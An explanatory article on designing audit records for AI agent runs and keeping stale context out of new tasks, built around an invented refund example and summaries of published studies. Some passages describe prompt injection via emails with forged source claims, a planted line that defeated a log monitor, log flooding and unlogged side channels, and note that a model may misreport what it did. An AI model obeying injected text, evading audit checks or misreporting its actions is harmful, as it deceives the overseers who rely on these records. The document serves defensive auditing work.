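# Audit Records of AI Agent Runs, and Keeping Old Context Out of New Tasks

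## What an agent run leaves behind and where it is kept

An AI agent consists of a large language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as a database query or a shell command. The program carries out the action, returns the result to the model as text and calls the model again. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and run IT systems, and one job can take hundreds of rounds. Since the agent edits files and sends messages as it goes, people need a record of the run so they can later find out what the agent did, resume a run that broke off, or prove to someone else that the agent stayed within its instructions.

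The record of an agent run is mostly the same kind of text that the model receives as input, and the model's behaviour depends on that input. If Monday's record goes into Tuesday's prompt, it will affect Tuesday's work. Keeping a record and showing it to the model are therefore separate decisions, even though agent software often shows old material by default.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The program builds a prompt around that request and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, here a command that prints the README. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the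 extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a message for the user. The main product of the run is often outside the conversation, such as a changed file on the user's disk.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word harness for all the code that runs between model calls. The harness runs the tools, assembles the prompt, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. In Codex, the prompt it assembles also includes tool definitions, a list of folders the agent may write to, standing instructions from several sources, and the current directory, so someone who reads only the user's message sees a small part of what the model received.

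Codex also sends complete requests. Its harness resends the whole conversation history, including messages and tool calls from earlier turns, rather than pointing to a copy on the server. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. Eventually the prompt approaches the context window, the largest number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one call, and the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Engineers call this compaction.

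Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, a design for a database that would hold agent runs, give names to the parts of this process. One request to the model, together with the response and the tool execution that follows, makes a step. The steps between a user's message and the agent's reply make a turn, and the turns spent on a task make a session. An agent can also start sub-agents, each with steps of its own, so a session may branch like a tree. The stored record of a session, with its messages, tool calls, results, settings and timings, is a trace. (Zheng and Yang, like many researchers, say "trajectory".)

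Sessions are less clearly bounded than these definitions suggest. On the model-serving platform that Zheng and Yang operate, requests from the same workflow sometimes arrived days apart, and a few sessions lasted weeks. When requests carry no session identifier, software has to infer from their content which ones belong together. It can mistakenly split one session or merge separate ones, including tasks from two different people.

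### Where the state sits

In an invented example, an agent at an online shop investigates a disputed refund for customer one on Monday. The finance team does not want the investigation to touch live accounts, so it copies the customer's transactions into a test ledger and gives the agent the temporary rule "use only the test ledger". The agent queries that ledger, reads some emails, writes a file of findings and stops. On Tuesday a colleague asks the same agent to prepare a refund report for customer two.

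By Monday evening the refund job has left traces in several places. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four stores that an agent reads and writes, and the job could leave something in each.

| Store | What it holds | What Monday could leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The prompt, plus whatever the model server has cached from it | The rule, ledger rows and emails, for as long as the server keeps them |
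| Session history | The full transcript of one run, outside the prompt | Every message, tool call and result |
| Environment | Whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or applications | The file of findings |
| Persistent memory | Notes, facts and procedures for later runs | A note that refund work uses the test ledger |

The harness constantly moves material between these stores, such as when it loads rule files and old notes into the prompt or writes new notes from the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the serious failures happen during such transfers, and they sort these failures into three kinds. A transfer can admit unchecked content, as when a customer's email contains text that the model treats as an instruction. A rewrite can lose information, as in the last row of the table, where the note keeps the rule but omits the word "temporary". A restoration can also be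 incomplete. For example, the finance team might undo the agent's changes to its files while the model server still holds state from the steps the team meant to discard.

None of the four stores makes a good home for evidence. The agent can change the environment and its own persistent memory, a rollback cuts pieces out of the session history, and the working context disappears. Shah and Kathrotia therefore put the audit log in a separate store, together with the approvals that are currently in force, and give the agent no means of modifying it. The harness writes the entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. (Which fields an entry needs is a question of its own.)

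This arrangement protects the record from the agent and from anyone who manipulates the agent through a web page or an email. It gives less protection against the company that runs the agent. Shah and Kathrotia assume an honest harness and do not consider an operator who can rewrite the store, so an outside auditor who distrusts the operator would need further safeguards.

### Evidence, recovery and later reasoning

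Products often put all of this under the heading of "memory", although Monday's leftovers can serve purposes that have little in common.

One purpose of the record is to give people evidence. A reviewer wants a complete record of the run, including dead ends and mistakes, and some assurance that nobody has edited it since.

Another purpose of the log is recovery after a crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service in which the log (which Anthropic calls the "session"), the harness and the agent's workspace all shared one container, an isolated software environment. When the container failed, the log was lost. When the container got stuck, an engineer had to open a shell inside it to find out why, even though it often held user data. Anthropic then moved the log out of the container. The harness now writes each event to an append-only log,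 and if the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that one can reconstruct a whole run from this log at any point. A log used for recovery has to meet a lower standard than one used as evidence, because it has to be accurate only until the job is finished.

Agent runs also leave material for later reasoning, one of the six uses of agent traces that Zheng and Yang list. Software distils lessons from past runs and supplies them to future ones, so the originals don't have to be replayed. Such a store works best when it is selective and someone corrects it.

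These requirements conflict when one store has to meet all of them. The test-ledger rule, for example, lapses on Tuesday morning. A store for later reasoning should then drop it, but an audit store has to keep it, with its dates, so that people can understand why the agent ignored the live ledger on Monday. A recovery store also needs it for as long as somebody might resume Monday's run, because the resumed run should obey it again. Correcting a shared copy for Tuesday's agent destroys evidence about Monday, while preserving it for the auditors leaves a lapsed rule where the agent can find it. Current memory products don't help much with preserving evidence. Zheng and Yang observe that systems such as Mem0 and Letta keep the extracted memories but typically expose no complete link back to the run that produced them.

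Stored material can end up authorising actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one task to the next, gives several examples: a stored preference silently fixes the arguments of a tool call, a cached credential grants access after the user meant it to lapse, and a months-old summary outweighs fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. The survey counts task lists, permissions and audit trails as persistent state alongside memories. If an agent resets after each task, a designer can reason about safety one task at a time by checking the current prompt and tool calls. When state persists, those checks are no longer enough. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that more of the effort went into accumulating and retrieving state than into governing it or giving it up. They describe their corpus as a map of the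 field and do not claim it is exhaustive.

### Persistence and promotion

Persistence means that a record is stored. The record reaches the model only through promotion, which moves it into the working context of a step.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that several users share, uses *S* for the stored state. A write function *W* updates *S* after each interaction. When a later user *u* makes a request *x*, a read function *R* selects a view of the state, *z* = *R*(*S*, *u*, *x*), and the agent's output and actions are a function *f*(*u*, *x*, *z*). Persistence happens in *W* and promotion happens in *R*, so even an enormous *S* has no effect on the output if *R* returns nothing. An audit store in effect has a *W* but no *R* that leads to the model.

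Within one conversation, Codex's *R* returns everything until compaction begins. This is sensible for a coding job, since the model can hardly edit a file without the text it has just read. Anthropic's service separates the two functions more clearly. Its engineers use the heading "The session is not Claude's context window" (Claude is Anthropic's model). Their interface lets the harness fetch chosen slices of the log, such as the few events before a particular moment, and transform them before the model receives them.

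Their reason is that it's hard to know in advance which parts of a long run a later step will need, and anything the harness drops from the prompt without storing elsewhere is lost permanently. This is a reason to store much of the run but add only a little of it to the prompt. Even when the log is kept separate from the prompt, a single call can retrieve it, so what the model receives still depends on how the harness is written.

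### Hidden context coupling

When promotion goes unnoticed, it creates hidden context coupling, in which one task influences another through state that the second task's visible request and settings do not show. This is not a standard term. Researchers have described overlapping problems by names including state contamination, cross-user contamination and "context bleeding", and *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) uses "carryover" for a class of attacks.

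This can also happen without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how an agent can turn a passing request into a permanent default during ordinary conversation. *Are You Sure?* (2026) includes a scenario in which a secretarial agent schedules a health appointment and then books a flight, and the user's recent heart surgery appears in the booking's "special requirements" field.

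The closest published parallel to the refund case comes from Yang and colleagues. In their example, one user of a hospital database asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user, who means the calendar year, asks the same question without the explanation and gets the wrong number. When Yang and colleagues ran each later task with and without the earlier interaction in the stored state, the output differed in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset. They wrote the misleading conventions themselves, paired them with related tasks, and used GPT-4o, now an old model. The figures therefore show how easily the problem arises under conditions that favour it, not how often it arises in a real office. Larger models may not solve the problem. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented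 LLM Systems* reports contamination in all 20 models tested, and finds that its persistence depended on the type of contamination rather than on model scale.

Reading the stored material does not always reveal its influence. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had several agents take part in online discussions and ran each discussion twice, once with a hostile first responder and once with a constructive one. When later agents received only a running summary and the message they were replying to, the summary of the hostile version could pass a standard toxicity filter and still make their replies more toxic than the summary of the constructive version did. Such a summary might mention "strong disagreement" but contain no insults. They tested tone with a small model, and a ledger rule is a different sort of content, but the result suggests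 that a note's clean appearance is weak evidence that it is harmless.

Coupling, as defined above, is broader than the contamination that Yang and colleagues measure, which includes only harmful transfers between different users. An unseen influence that improves the answer, or that links two tasks of the same user, also counts as coupling, because nobody who relies on the second task can tell what influenced it.

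On Tuesday at the shop, the colleague might ask for a refund report on customer two without naming a ledger. The harness could then search persistent memory for "refund", find Monday's note and add it to the prompt. The agent would query the test ledger, which has no entries for customer two, and report that the customer has received no refunds. No tool would have returned an error, and the report would look normal.

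A good record of Monday's run would show a reviewer who issued the test-ledger rule, which job it covered and when it lapsed. The reviewer could also trace each query to its result, read the whole prompt behind each step, including the parts nobody typed, and confirm that the agent never opened the live ledger. The record can stay in storage for years without affecting customer two. Tuesday's prompt should contain neither the lapsed rule nor customer one's emails. If Monday's work revealed something generally useful, for example that the ledger books a partial refund as two entries, a person or an explicit policy can admit that one fact to Tuesday's task. Tuesday's record should then show where the fact came from.

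## Choosing what to record

Suppose customer two complains on Wednesday. The shop had refunded part of her order weeks earlier, but Tuesday's report said she had received no refund. A reviewer wants to know which ledger the agent queried, why it chose that ledger, where the instruction came from, and which job the instruction's author meant it for. The reviewer can find out only if the harness recorded the relevant details on Monday and Tuesday. A harness can record anything from a bare list of tool calls to everything that moved into or out of the prompt.

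### Tool calls only

The simplest useful record is a log of actions. Each time the agent calls a tool, the harness records the tool's name, arguments, time and usually the result. Tuesday's log would contain a query with the arguments "ledger: test, customer: 2" and an empty result, so the reviewer would see within seconds that the agent looked in the wrong ledger.

The reviewer would not learn why. The harness loaded Monday's note into the prompt before the first tool call, so nothing in the log connects the note with the query. (If the agent had searched its memory through a tool, the log would at least contain the search.)

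Tool logs also tend to leave out permissions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers fed existing agent logs into a monitor that checks rules about when events may happen, such as "no payment before an approval". The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The monitor caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs.

A log that records approvals can still mislead if it omits how often the agent used each one. Suppose the finance team approves one refund, and the agent pays it, crashes and resumes. The resumed agent may pay again under the same approval, and the log would show two payments that both look authorised. The harness therefore has to count the uses of each approval and store the count outside the prompt, where a crash or a rollback can't reset it.

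### Standard tracing spans

Engineers who run web services use tracing to follow a request through many programs. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with its name, start time, end time and attributes. Spans nest, so the span for a page load may contain one for a database query. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for this data, and its conventions for generative AI extend them to agents. The database company Greptime (2026) points out that tracing previously had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent.

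OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the record of each model call to include the type of operation and the provider, as well as the requested model and a conversation identifier when these are available. They recommend also recording the model that actually answered, the temperature (a setting for how varied the output is), the provider's identifier for the response, and the number of input and output tokens.

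The conventions make recording content opt-in, including the messages in the prompt, the model's replies, the standing instructions, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Software should leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of the trace unless an operator asks for them, because they are often large and likely to contain personal data.

With the default settings, Tuesday's trace would show that the agent ran a tool called something like "query_ledger", that the call took 40 milliseconds and that it raised no error. It would not include the call's arguments, which contain the ledger's name. The standard trace is therefore less useful than the crude tool log for this mistake, but much better for finding a slow step, a failed call, the sub-agent that used most of the tokens, or the date the provider began serving a different model version. An unusually high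 input token count might even lead the reviewer to suspect that the prompt contained something besides the colleague's request.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. They now include memory operations and planning steps, so a harness that emits these could record that it had read a stored note on Tuesday.

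Existing software may not emit the standard fields for some time. OpenTelemetry asks tools built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep their old format by default, and to switch only when the operator sets a particular variable. Two products can therefore support the conventions but use different field names. Developers must also connect each agent framework to the conventions by hand. A November blog post (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes this work as finding places to attach the recording code, mapping the framework's operations to the standard ones, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes.

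### The exact request

A harness can also save each request it sends, including standing instructions, old messages, tool definitions and settings. In Tuesday's first request, the reviewer would find a note above the colleague's message saying that refund work uses the test ledger. Jeremy Daly's *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems*, a practitioner's guide, lists "What did the agent know at decision time?" among the questions that an event log should answer, and a saved request largely answers it.

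OpenTelemetry's opt-in attributes can hold most of this, with the messages in the order the harness sent them. However, the conventions let recording software filter or shorten messages, and an operator can attach code that changes them before they are recorded. A trace with content capture switched on may therefore contain an edited version of the prompt. A team that needs the exact request should save it just before it leaves the harness, or at least save its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.

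Full requests take up space because a harness like Codex resends the whole history at every step. The harness can avoid most of the duplication by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces each request contained and in what order.

The saved request shows that the note was there, but not its author, date or scope. If the harness shortened the history halfway through a run, the reviewer could compare the requests from before and after to see which sentences disappeared, but not whether anyone was still relying on them. A request can also omit information that was available to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which state left on the model server after an aborted branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request did not contain the discarded text.

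Some questions concern the organisation around the agent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need the model version that was live at the time, the prompt template and the generation settings, and the saved request would supply much of that. They also need to know who approved the deployment and whether anyone made an emergency change. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want organisations to version prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, and to log who changed them and when.

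In their second scenario, a clinic suspects that an assistant for drafting visit notes has contributed to missed follow-up appointments. The investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with little editing. They couldn't learn this from even a perfect archive of requests, because clinicians edit the drafts after the model has finished.

### Movements between stores

The most detailed option is to record each transfer of material between the agent's four stores. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish eight such transfers and specify a record for each.

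| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result, email or web page enters the prompt | Its source, hash, and labels for trust and sensitivity; the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool definitions and old notes | A hash of each item; the decision to admit each note |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older messages | Identifiers and user constraints that survived or disappeared; a pointer to the full transcript |
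| Memory write | The agent or harness saves a note | The text behind the note, the writer, and how much authority the note carries |
| Consolidation | Software merges or rewrites notes | The original notes; any entries that the new one replaces or revokes |
| Action | The agent uses a tool | The tool, its arguments and the inputs behind them; the approval and its use count |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | The restored snapshots, the server's cache identifiers, and effects that had already taken place |
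| Delegation | The agent hands work to a sub-agent | The task, context and permissions it passed on; the result it got back |

With these records the reviewer can work backwards from Tuesday's query. The record of context assembly identifies the note that the harness loaded. The record of the memory write identifies the Monday session in which the note was written and the message in which the finance team gave the rule. In that message, the finance team said that the rule was temporary and covered only the investigation of customer one, but the note omits the word "temporary".

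This chain has to be nearly complete to be of much use. Shah and Kathrotia cite work on a memory store shared by several agents, in which software blocked entries derived from sensitive data. The software needed records of 75 to 90 per cent of the links between entries and their sources to stop the leaks the researchers had measured.

Trust labels are awkward to maintain when the harness rewrites text. Suppose it combines the finance team's rule and a customer's email in one summary. If it gives the summary the lower of the two trust levels, the rule counts as untrusted. If it gives the summary the higher level, anything the customer wrote is trusted as much as the finance team's rule. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that harnesses summarise trusted and untrusted messages separately, or track the source of each claim within a summary.

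A complete chain also doesn't fully show what caused a decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. The harness can't observe influence directly. It can record that the note was in Tuesday's prompt along with everything else, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the model would have picked the live ledger without the note.

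### Why the harness writes the record

An account that the model writes at the end of each step could be wrong, although relying on it would be simpler. The model also reads the hostile text that an attacker wants to keep out of the record, and that text could influence the account. For example, an email can contain the words "source: finance department", and the model may treat them as true. The harness can label the email correctly because it fetched the email from a customer's mailbox.

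The study of replayed logs that Shah and Kathrotia cite tested a version of this attack. Its check trusted statements about origin inside a tool's output, and a single planted line kept it from flagging most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that the harness had issued fixed the problem.

Even an honest model would lack much of the information an audit record needs. It isn't told when compaction removes a sentence from its prompt, can't reliably count how often earlier steps used an approval, and doesn't see how the harness chose among stored notes. Jeremy Daly's sample log entry for a memory search contains the identifier of the one note retrieved, the number of candidates (32) and the version of the access policy. A model that receives only the retrieved note could not have written that entry.

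Some companies do their recording at a gateway, a program between their applications and the model providers. This is convenient because one gateway can cover many applications, but Wang notes that a gateway misses local tools, planning inside the application and any call that goes around it.

The harness can miss actions too. If the agent runs a script that contacts three other servers, the harness may log only a single command. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels and attempts to flood the log with events among the attacks their design does not address.

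### One record from Monday

Shah and Kathrotia use the same format, with six groups of fields, for all eight transfers. The right-hand column below shows example values for the agent's first query on Monday, before it had read any emails. The values are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| Group | Fields | Monday's query |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Type of transfer, session, step, hash of the previous record, harness timestamp | Action; session refund-1; step 1; previous record 8c1f; Monday 10:14:07 |
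| Authority | Acting component, responsible person or body, permission in force, approval and its use count | Model; finance team; may read the test ledger; approval A-31, used once |
| Inputs | Identifier, hash and labels of each piece of text behind the transfer | s1, "use only the test ledger": hash 42ab, trusted, internal. s2, the request to investigate customer one: hash 9e07, trusted, personal data |
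| Outputs | Identifier, hash and labels of what came out; pointers to full text stored elsewhere | s3, a query with ledger = test and customer = 1: hash d15c, trusted, personal data; full text in file 5510 |
| Checks and constraints | Each check, its result and its type; user constraints in force; details specific to the transfer | "Ledger is test": passed, done by code. Constraint: the rule in s1, until the investigation ends |
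| Saved state | Snapshots of environment, transcript and memory, tied to the model server's cache and session | Files f1, transcript t1, memory m1; the provider does not expose its cache |

The returned ledger rows get their own observation record. When the harness saves the note about refund work in the evening, it writes a memory-write record with s1 as the input and the note as the output. The hash of the previous record makes later changes to the log detectable, which matters once someone has a motive to edit it.

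Ordinary code can handle some checks, such as comparing the ledger's name with an allowed value or confirming that an account number survived compaction. Judging whether a summary preserved the meaning of "use only the test ledger" usually takes a model, which requires another call and exposes that model to any hostile text in the material that could fool it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness extract the user's constraints before untrusted content enters the prompt. After compaction, a model judges whether each constraint is still in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The harness stores the model's prompt and answer so a reviewer can check the judgment later.

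### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia built this recording layer in Python and tried it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, though they included actions that could look suspicious, such as privileged actions with a valid approval. The other half contained planted faults from six families, with 20 runs in each:

- a hostile instruction in retrieved content, with a forged statement of its source
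- a user constraint that disappears during compaction, either outright or through paraphrase
- a merged note that keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use
- an approval that the agent uses again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves old state on the model server
- a sub-agent that exceeds its permissions or mishandles labelled data

They compared their records with standard OpenTelemetry spans and with a log of tool calls. In the table, recall is the share of faulty runs that a method flagged, and false alarms are the share of clean runs it flagged. Step attribution is the share of faulty runs in which it found the exact step where the fault began.

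| Record | Recall | False alarms | Step attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by code only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The standard spans raised so many false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked like violations. Checks by code alone missed ten runs. In all ten, a summary had lost a constraint in paraphrasing but kept every identifier. Adding the model-based checks caught eight of them.

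Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see how much each contributed to finding the right step. Attribution fell from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent without the inputs and outputs that link one record to the next. It fell to 65.0 per cent without the authority and saved-state fields, and to 83.3 per cent without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

These results need to be discounted heavily because Shah and Kathrotia designed the record format, the faults and the test, and the ablations show how closely these fit together. The full records located the fault in 118 of 120 faulty runs. Removing three groups of fields in turn lost 60, 40 and 18 of those, which add up to exactly 118. This suggests that each fault depended on only one group, and real failures are unlikely to divide so neatly. The test still gives good reason to think that ordinary spans and tool logs lack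 the information needed to find faults like these, since analysis cannot recover an approval count that was never recorded. But it gives little idea of how many real failures the full records would catch, and Shah and Kathrotia themselves call for wider tests on live workloads.

The time and storage measurements depend less on the choice of faults. Over 20,000 operations, seven of the eight kinds of transfer took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds because the code had to compare identifiers before and after. The mean record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records. These numbers exclude the full text, which the harness stores separately, and the model-based checks, each of which takes far longer than a few microseconds.

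A team with an existing harness can add the records in stages. Shah and Kathrotia would begin with tool calls, their approvals and timestamps, then label everything that enters the prompt and follow it into memory. They would next add records of compaction and consolidation, and finally records that tie snapshots to the model server. For the refund mistake, the labels that follow text into memory matter most, because they make it possible to trace the note back to the rule.

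### The model's reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but the harness often doesn't receive that text, which might help explain why the agent chose the test ledger. A provider may return only a summary, or an encrypted block that the harness can send back with the next request but can't read.

The harness can still keep whatever arrives. It should store a summary labeled as a summary, because a reviewer might otherwise take an omission as proof that the point was absent from the model's reasoning. It should store an encrypted block unchanged, since a resumed run may need it, along with a hash. The block lets a reviewer confirm which reasoning went back to the provider at a given step, though not what it contained. Other useful details are the exact model version, the number of reasoning tokens if the provider reports it, and the provider's identifier for the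 response. According to Jeremy Daly, OpenAI's Responses API assigns lasting identifiers of this kind. In a serious dispute, the company can use the identifier to ask the provider about a specific response, if the provider has kept the data.

Better tracing software won't fill the gap. Wang points out that spans can make it possible to reconstruct a run's path without exposing the model's private reasoning.

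Even the complete text would only be the model's own account of its behavior. Suppose Tuesday's reasoning contained the sentence "company policy requires the test ledger". The reviewer could check the record of context assembly, find the note that looks like a policy, and trace it to a temporary rule. Without that record, the reviewer might search for a policy that doesn't exist.

### Defaults in current tools

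Defaults matter because most teams discover what their tools record only after something has gone wrong. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture prompts and replies as long as operators could turn this off. Its later conventions leave this content out until an operator turns capture on. Greptime confirms that operators must explicitly enable capture for the OpenAI library for Python.

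Other products differ in what they record and what they call it. According to a complaint on Vercel's community forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, the company's AI development kit records prompts, replies and tools under its own field names, so outside tools such as Phoenix and Langfuse can't extract the text without a custom adapter. The kit may have changed since. Arize says its AX platform accepts standard spans and converts messages, token counts and tool inputs and outputs to its own format. Such conversion makes a trace easier to read, but it can't restore arguments the application never captured.

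TrueFoundry's gateway has an option to exclude request data, which removes inputs and outputs from exported spans but keeps token counts, timings and model details. Wang presents this as a privacy control. The option suggests that the gateway exports content by default, whereas OpenTelemetry leaves it out. TrueFoundry's separate agent harness also emits events for approvals, which many logs lack.

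Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export its telemetry through OpenTelemetry, according to Jeremy Daly. He also cites Anthropic's guidance on evaluations, which defines a transcript as the complete record of a run, including outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. An evaluation framework that follows this definition keeps far more than standard tracing does by default. Keeping this much is easier to justify in a test environment, where the tasks need not contain real customer data.

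None of these defaults would let the shop's reviewer trace events all the way back to Monday. Shah and Kathrotia find that current tracing schemas cover timestamps, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but omit trust labels, the origin of merged memories, and the number of times an agent has used an approval. The quickest way for a team to learn its own default is to run one harmless task and check whether the trace includes a tool call's arguments.

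### Redaction at capture

If the shop turns on content capture, its traces will soon contain names, addresses and bank details. It is safer for the harness to remove these before it writes the record than for the shop to remove them later, because the sensitive text then never reaches the tracing system, its backups or the vendor that hosts it.

OpenTelemetry supports this with a hook, which is the operator's own code that runs before the recording software writes anything. The hook receives the instructions, the messages and the span, and can change all of them. It should also run when the tracing system does not keep the span, to save space, so an operator can use it to send the full content to a separate store even if the trace keeps only a sample of calls.

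Redaction at capture is permanent, so whoever writes the rules has to guess what a reviewer will need. Suppose the harness replaces every customer's name with "[removed]", and a reviewer later wants to check whether one customer's data got into the prompt for another. This is the leak a privacy officer would most want to find, but the reviewer can't detect it from the record because both names now look the same.

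A keyed hash avoids this loss. The harness uses a secret key to turn each identifier into a code, and the same identifier always produces the same code. The reviewer can then see that customer one's code appears in Tuesday's prompt without learning the name. The key is necessary because account numbers are short and regular, so with an ordinary hash anyone could compute the codes for all possible numbers and look up the match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in audit records.

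Keyed hashes don't help with free text. A keyed hash of a whole email shows whether the same email turned up again, but a summary of the email gets an unrelated hash. A reviewer who suspects that the email contained a hidden instruction has to read the words. Redaction also interferes with rerunning a step, because the model would receive a different prompt from the original. If the harness hashes the request only after redaction, the reviewer can't confirm that a surviving copy of the original is genuine.

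It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The closest evidence Shah and Kathrotia cite is a study of agents that repair security flaws. Judges had to decide where a faulty repair first went wrong, and they agreed least when the trace kept only the final file. Those traces lacked intermediate steps, not names, so the comparison is loose, but the study suggests that incomplete records lead reviewers to different conclusions about the same run.

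For sensitive data, both sources recommend keeping identifiers, labels and hashes in the audit record and storing the full text separately, with its own access rules. Most of the shop's staff could then follow a chain of records without seeing any customer's details, and a reviewer with a good reason could open the few texts needed.

Screenshots are harder to handle. An agent using a web browser may take one at every step, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand of them take up hundreds of megabytes or more. A keyed hash can't replace an image the reviewer has to see, and the harness can't fetch the image again once the page has changed. The harness can crop the image or black out personal details before saving it, if it can tell which parts of the screen the reviewer won't need.

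## Storing and protecting the records

A harness that saves every request whole stores the same text many times over, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Take a run of 100 steps in which every step adds 2,000 tokens. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000, so the log holds

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

A harness that stores each message once needs 100 × 2,000 = 200,000 tokens for the same run. With *n* steps of *k* tokens each, the totals are *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 and *kn*, so whole requests take (*n* + 1)/2 times as much room. The factor is about 50 here and roughly doubles when the run gets twice as long. (Compaction slows the growth, since it shortens the requests that follow.)

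At four bytes per token, the rule of thumb Zheng and Yang use, the two logs come to about 40 megabytes and 0.8 megabytes. An online shop with a few dozen runs a day could store either, but a large model provider would find it much harder. Zheng and Yang estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre would produce about 35 petabytes of logs a day if it kept every input and output token. They assume a million Nvidia H100 chips at full load and 50 input tokens for each output token, so the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude.

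### Storing each message once

One way to avoid the repetition is to store text by content hash. The harness computes a hash of each message and uses the hash as the message's address. If the store already has an entry at that address, the harness writes nothing. For each request it then saves an ordered list of addresses. Part of Monday's refund investigation might look like this, with invented addresses:

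| Request | Saved list | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, b7, c3 | Standing instructions (a1), the test-ledger rule (b7), the request to investigate customer one (c3) |
| 2 | a1, b7, c3, d9, e2 | The agent's query (d9), the ledger rows (e2) |
| 3 | a1, b7, c3, d9, e2, f4, g8 | A mailbox search (f4), the emails it found (g8) |
| 4, after compaction | a1, h6 | A summary of everything after the standing instructions (h6) |

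To see what the model received at request 2, a reviewer fetches five texts and puts them in order. The list for request 4 shows that the old messages were no longer in the prompt, though they are still in the store.

The lists also take up space. Most of these systems use SHA-256 hashes as addresses, and each hash is 32 bytes long. If each of 100 steps adds one message, the lists contain 5,050 addresses in total, or about 160 kilobytes. Their total size grows with the square of the run's length, just as it does when whole requests are saved. After 1,000 steps without compaction, the lists would take up 16 megabytes, twice as much as the text. A harness can avoid this by saving each list as a pointer to the previous one plus the changes.

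Hashing also finds only exact repeats. If the standing instructions include the current time, every request contains a slightly different copy and the store keeps them all. Moving the time into a separate message solves this.

Saving only the newest turn each time and joining the turns later would be simpler still, and it works as long as the harness only adds to the prompt. Zheng and Yang examined a month of data from their own service, which handles half a trillion tokens a month, and report that in 80 per cent of sessions the harness altered earlier context by compacting the history, cutting down tool results or editing old messages. Suppose the summary h6 in the table leaves out the test-ledger rule. Joining the turns would produce a fourth request that still contained the rule, and a reviewer might conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction it no longer had.

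Zheng and Yang also found that 3,794 of 5,951 sampled sessions (64 per cent) never forked, meaning that each kept a single version of its history. They do not explain how this fits with alterations in 80 per cent of sessions. They add that the sessions that forked account for over 80 per cent of all versions, which works out at more than seven versions each on average. The 80 per cent figure for alterations may therefore describe versions, not sessions. On either reading, a store that can only append turns would misrepresent much of what the models received.

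Ordinary compression removes some of the repetition. Zheng and Yang exported data from their production PostgreSQL database and shrank it by a factor of about 20 with Zstandard, a general-purpose compressor. PostgreSQL's built-in compression achieved a factor of less than 2. Databases usually compress one page or block at a time, which doesn't remove repetition across blocks. A compressed export suits an archive that people rarely open, but it is awkward for daily use because software may have to unpack a lot of text to read one request.

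### Layouts for different readers

The best layout for the data on disk depends on how people will read it. Replaying a run is fastest when all of a session's data is stored together, because the replay reads the run's requests from first to last. To find out which tool fails most often, an engineer needs only the tool's name and status, but from every session. A column layout, which stores all the values of one field together, lets the database read those two fields and skip the long texts.

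To trace Tuesday's wrong query back to Monday's rule, a reviewer follows links from one record to the next and doesn't need to read a whole session or a whole field. Storing these links as a graph makes each one quick to follow.

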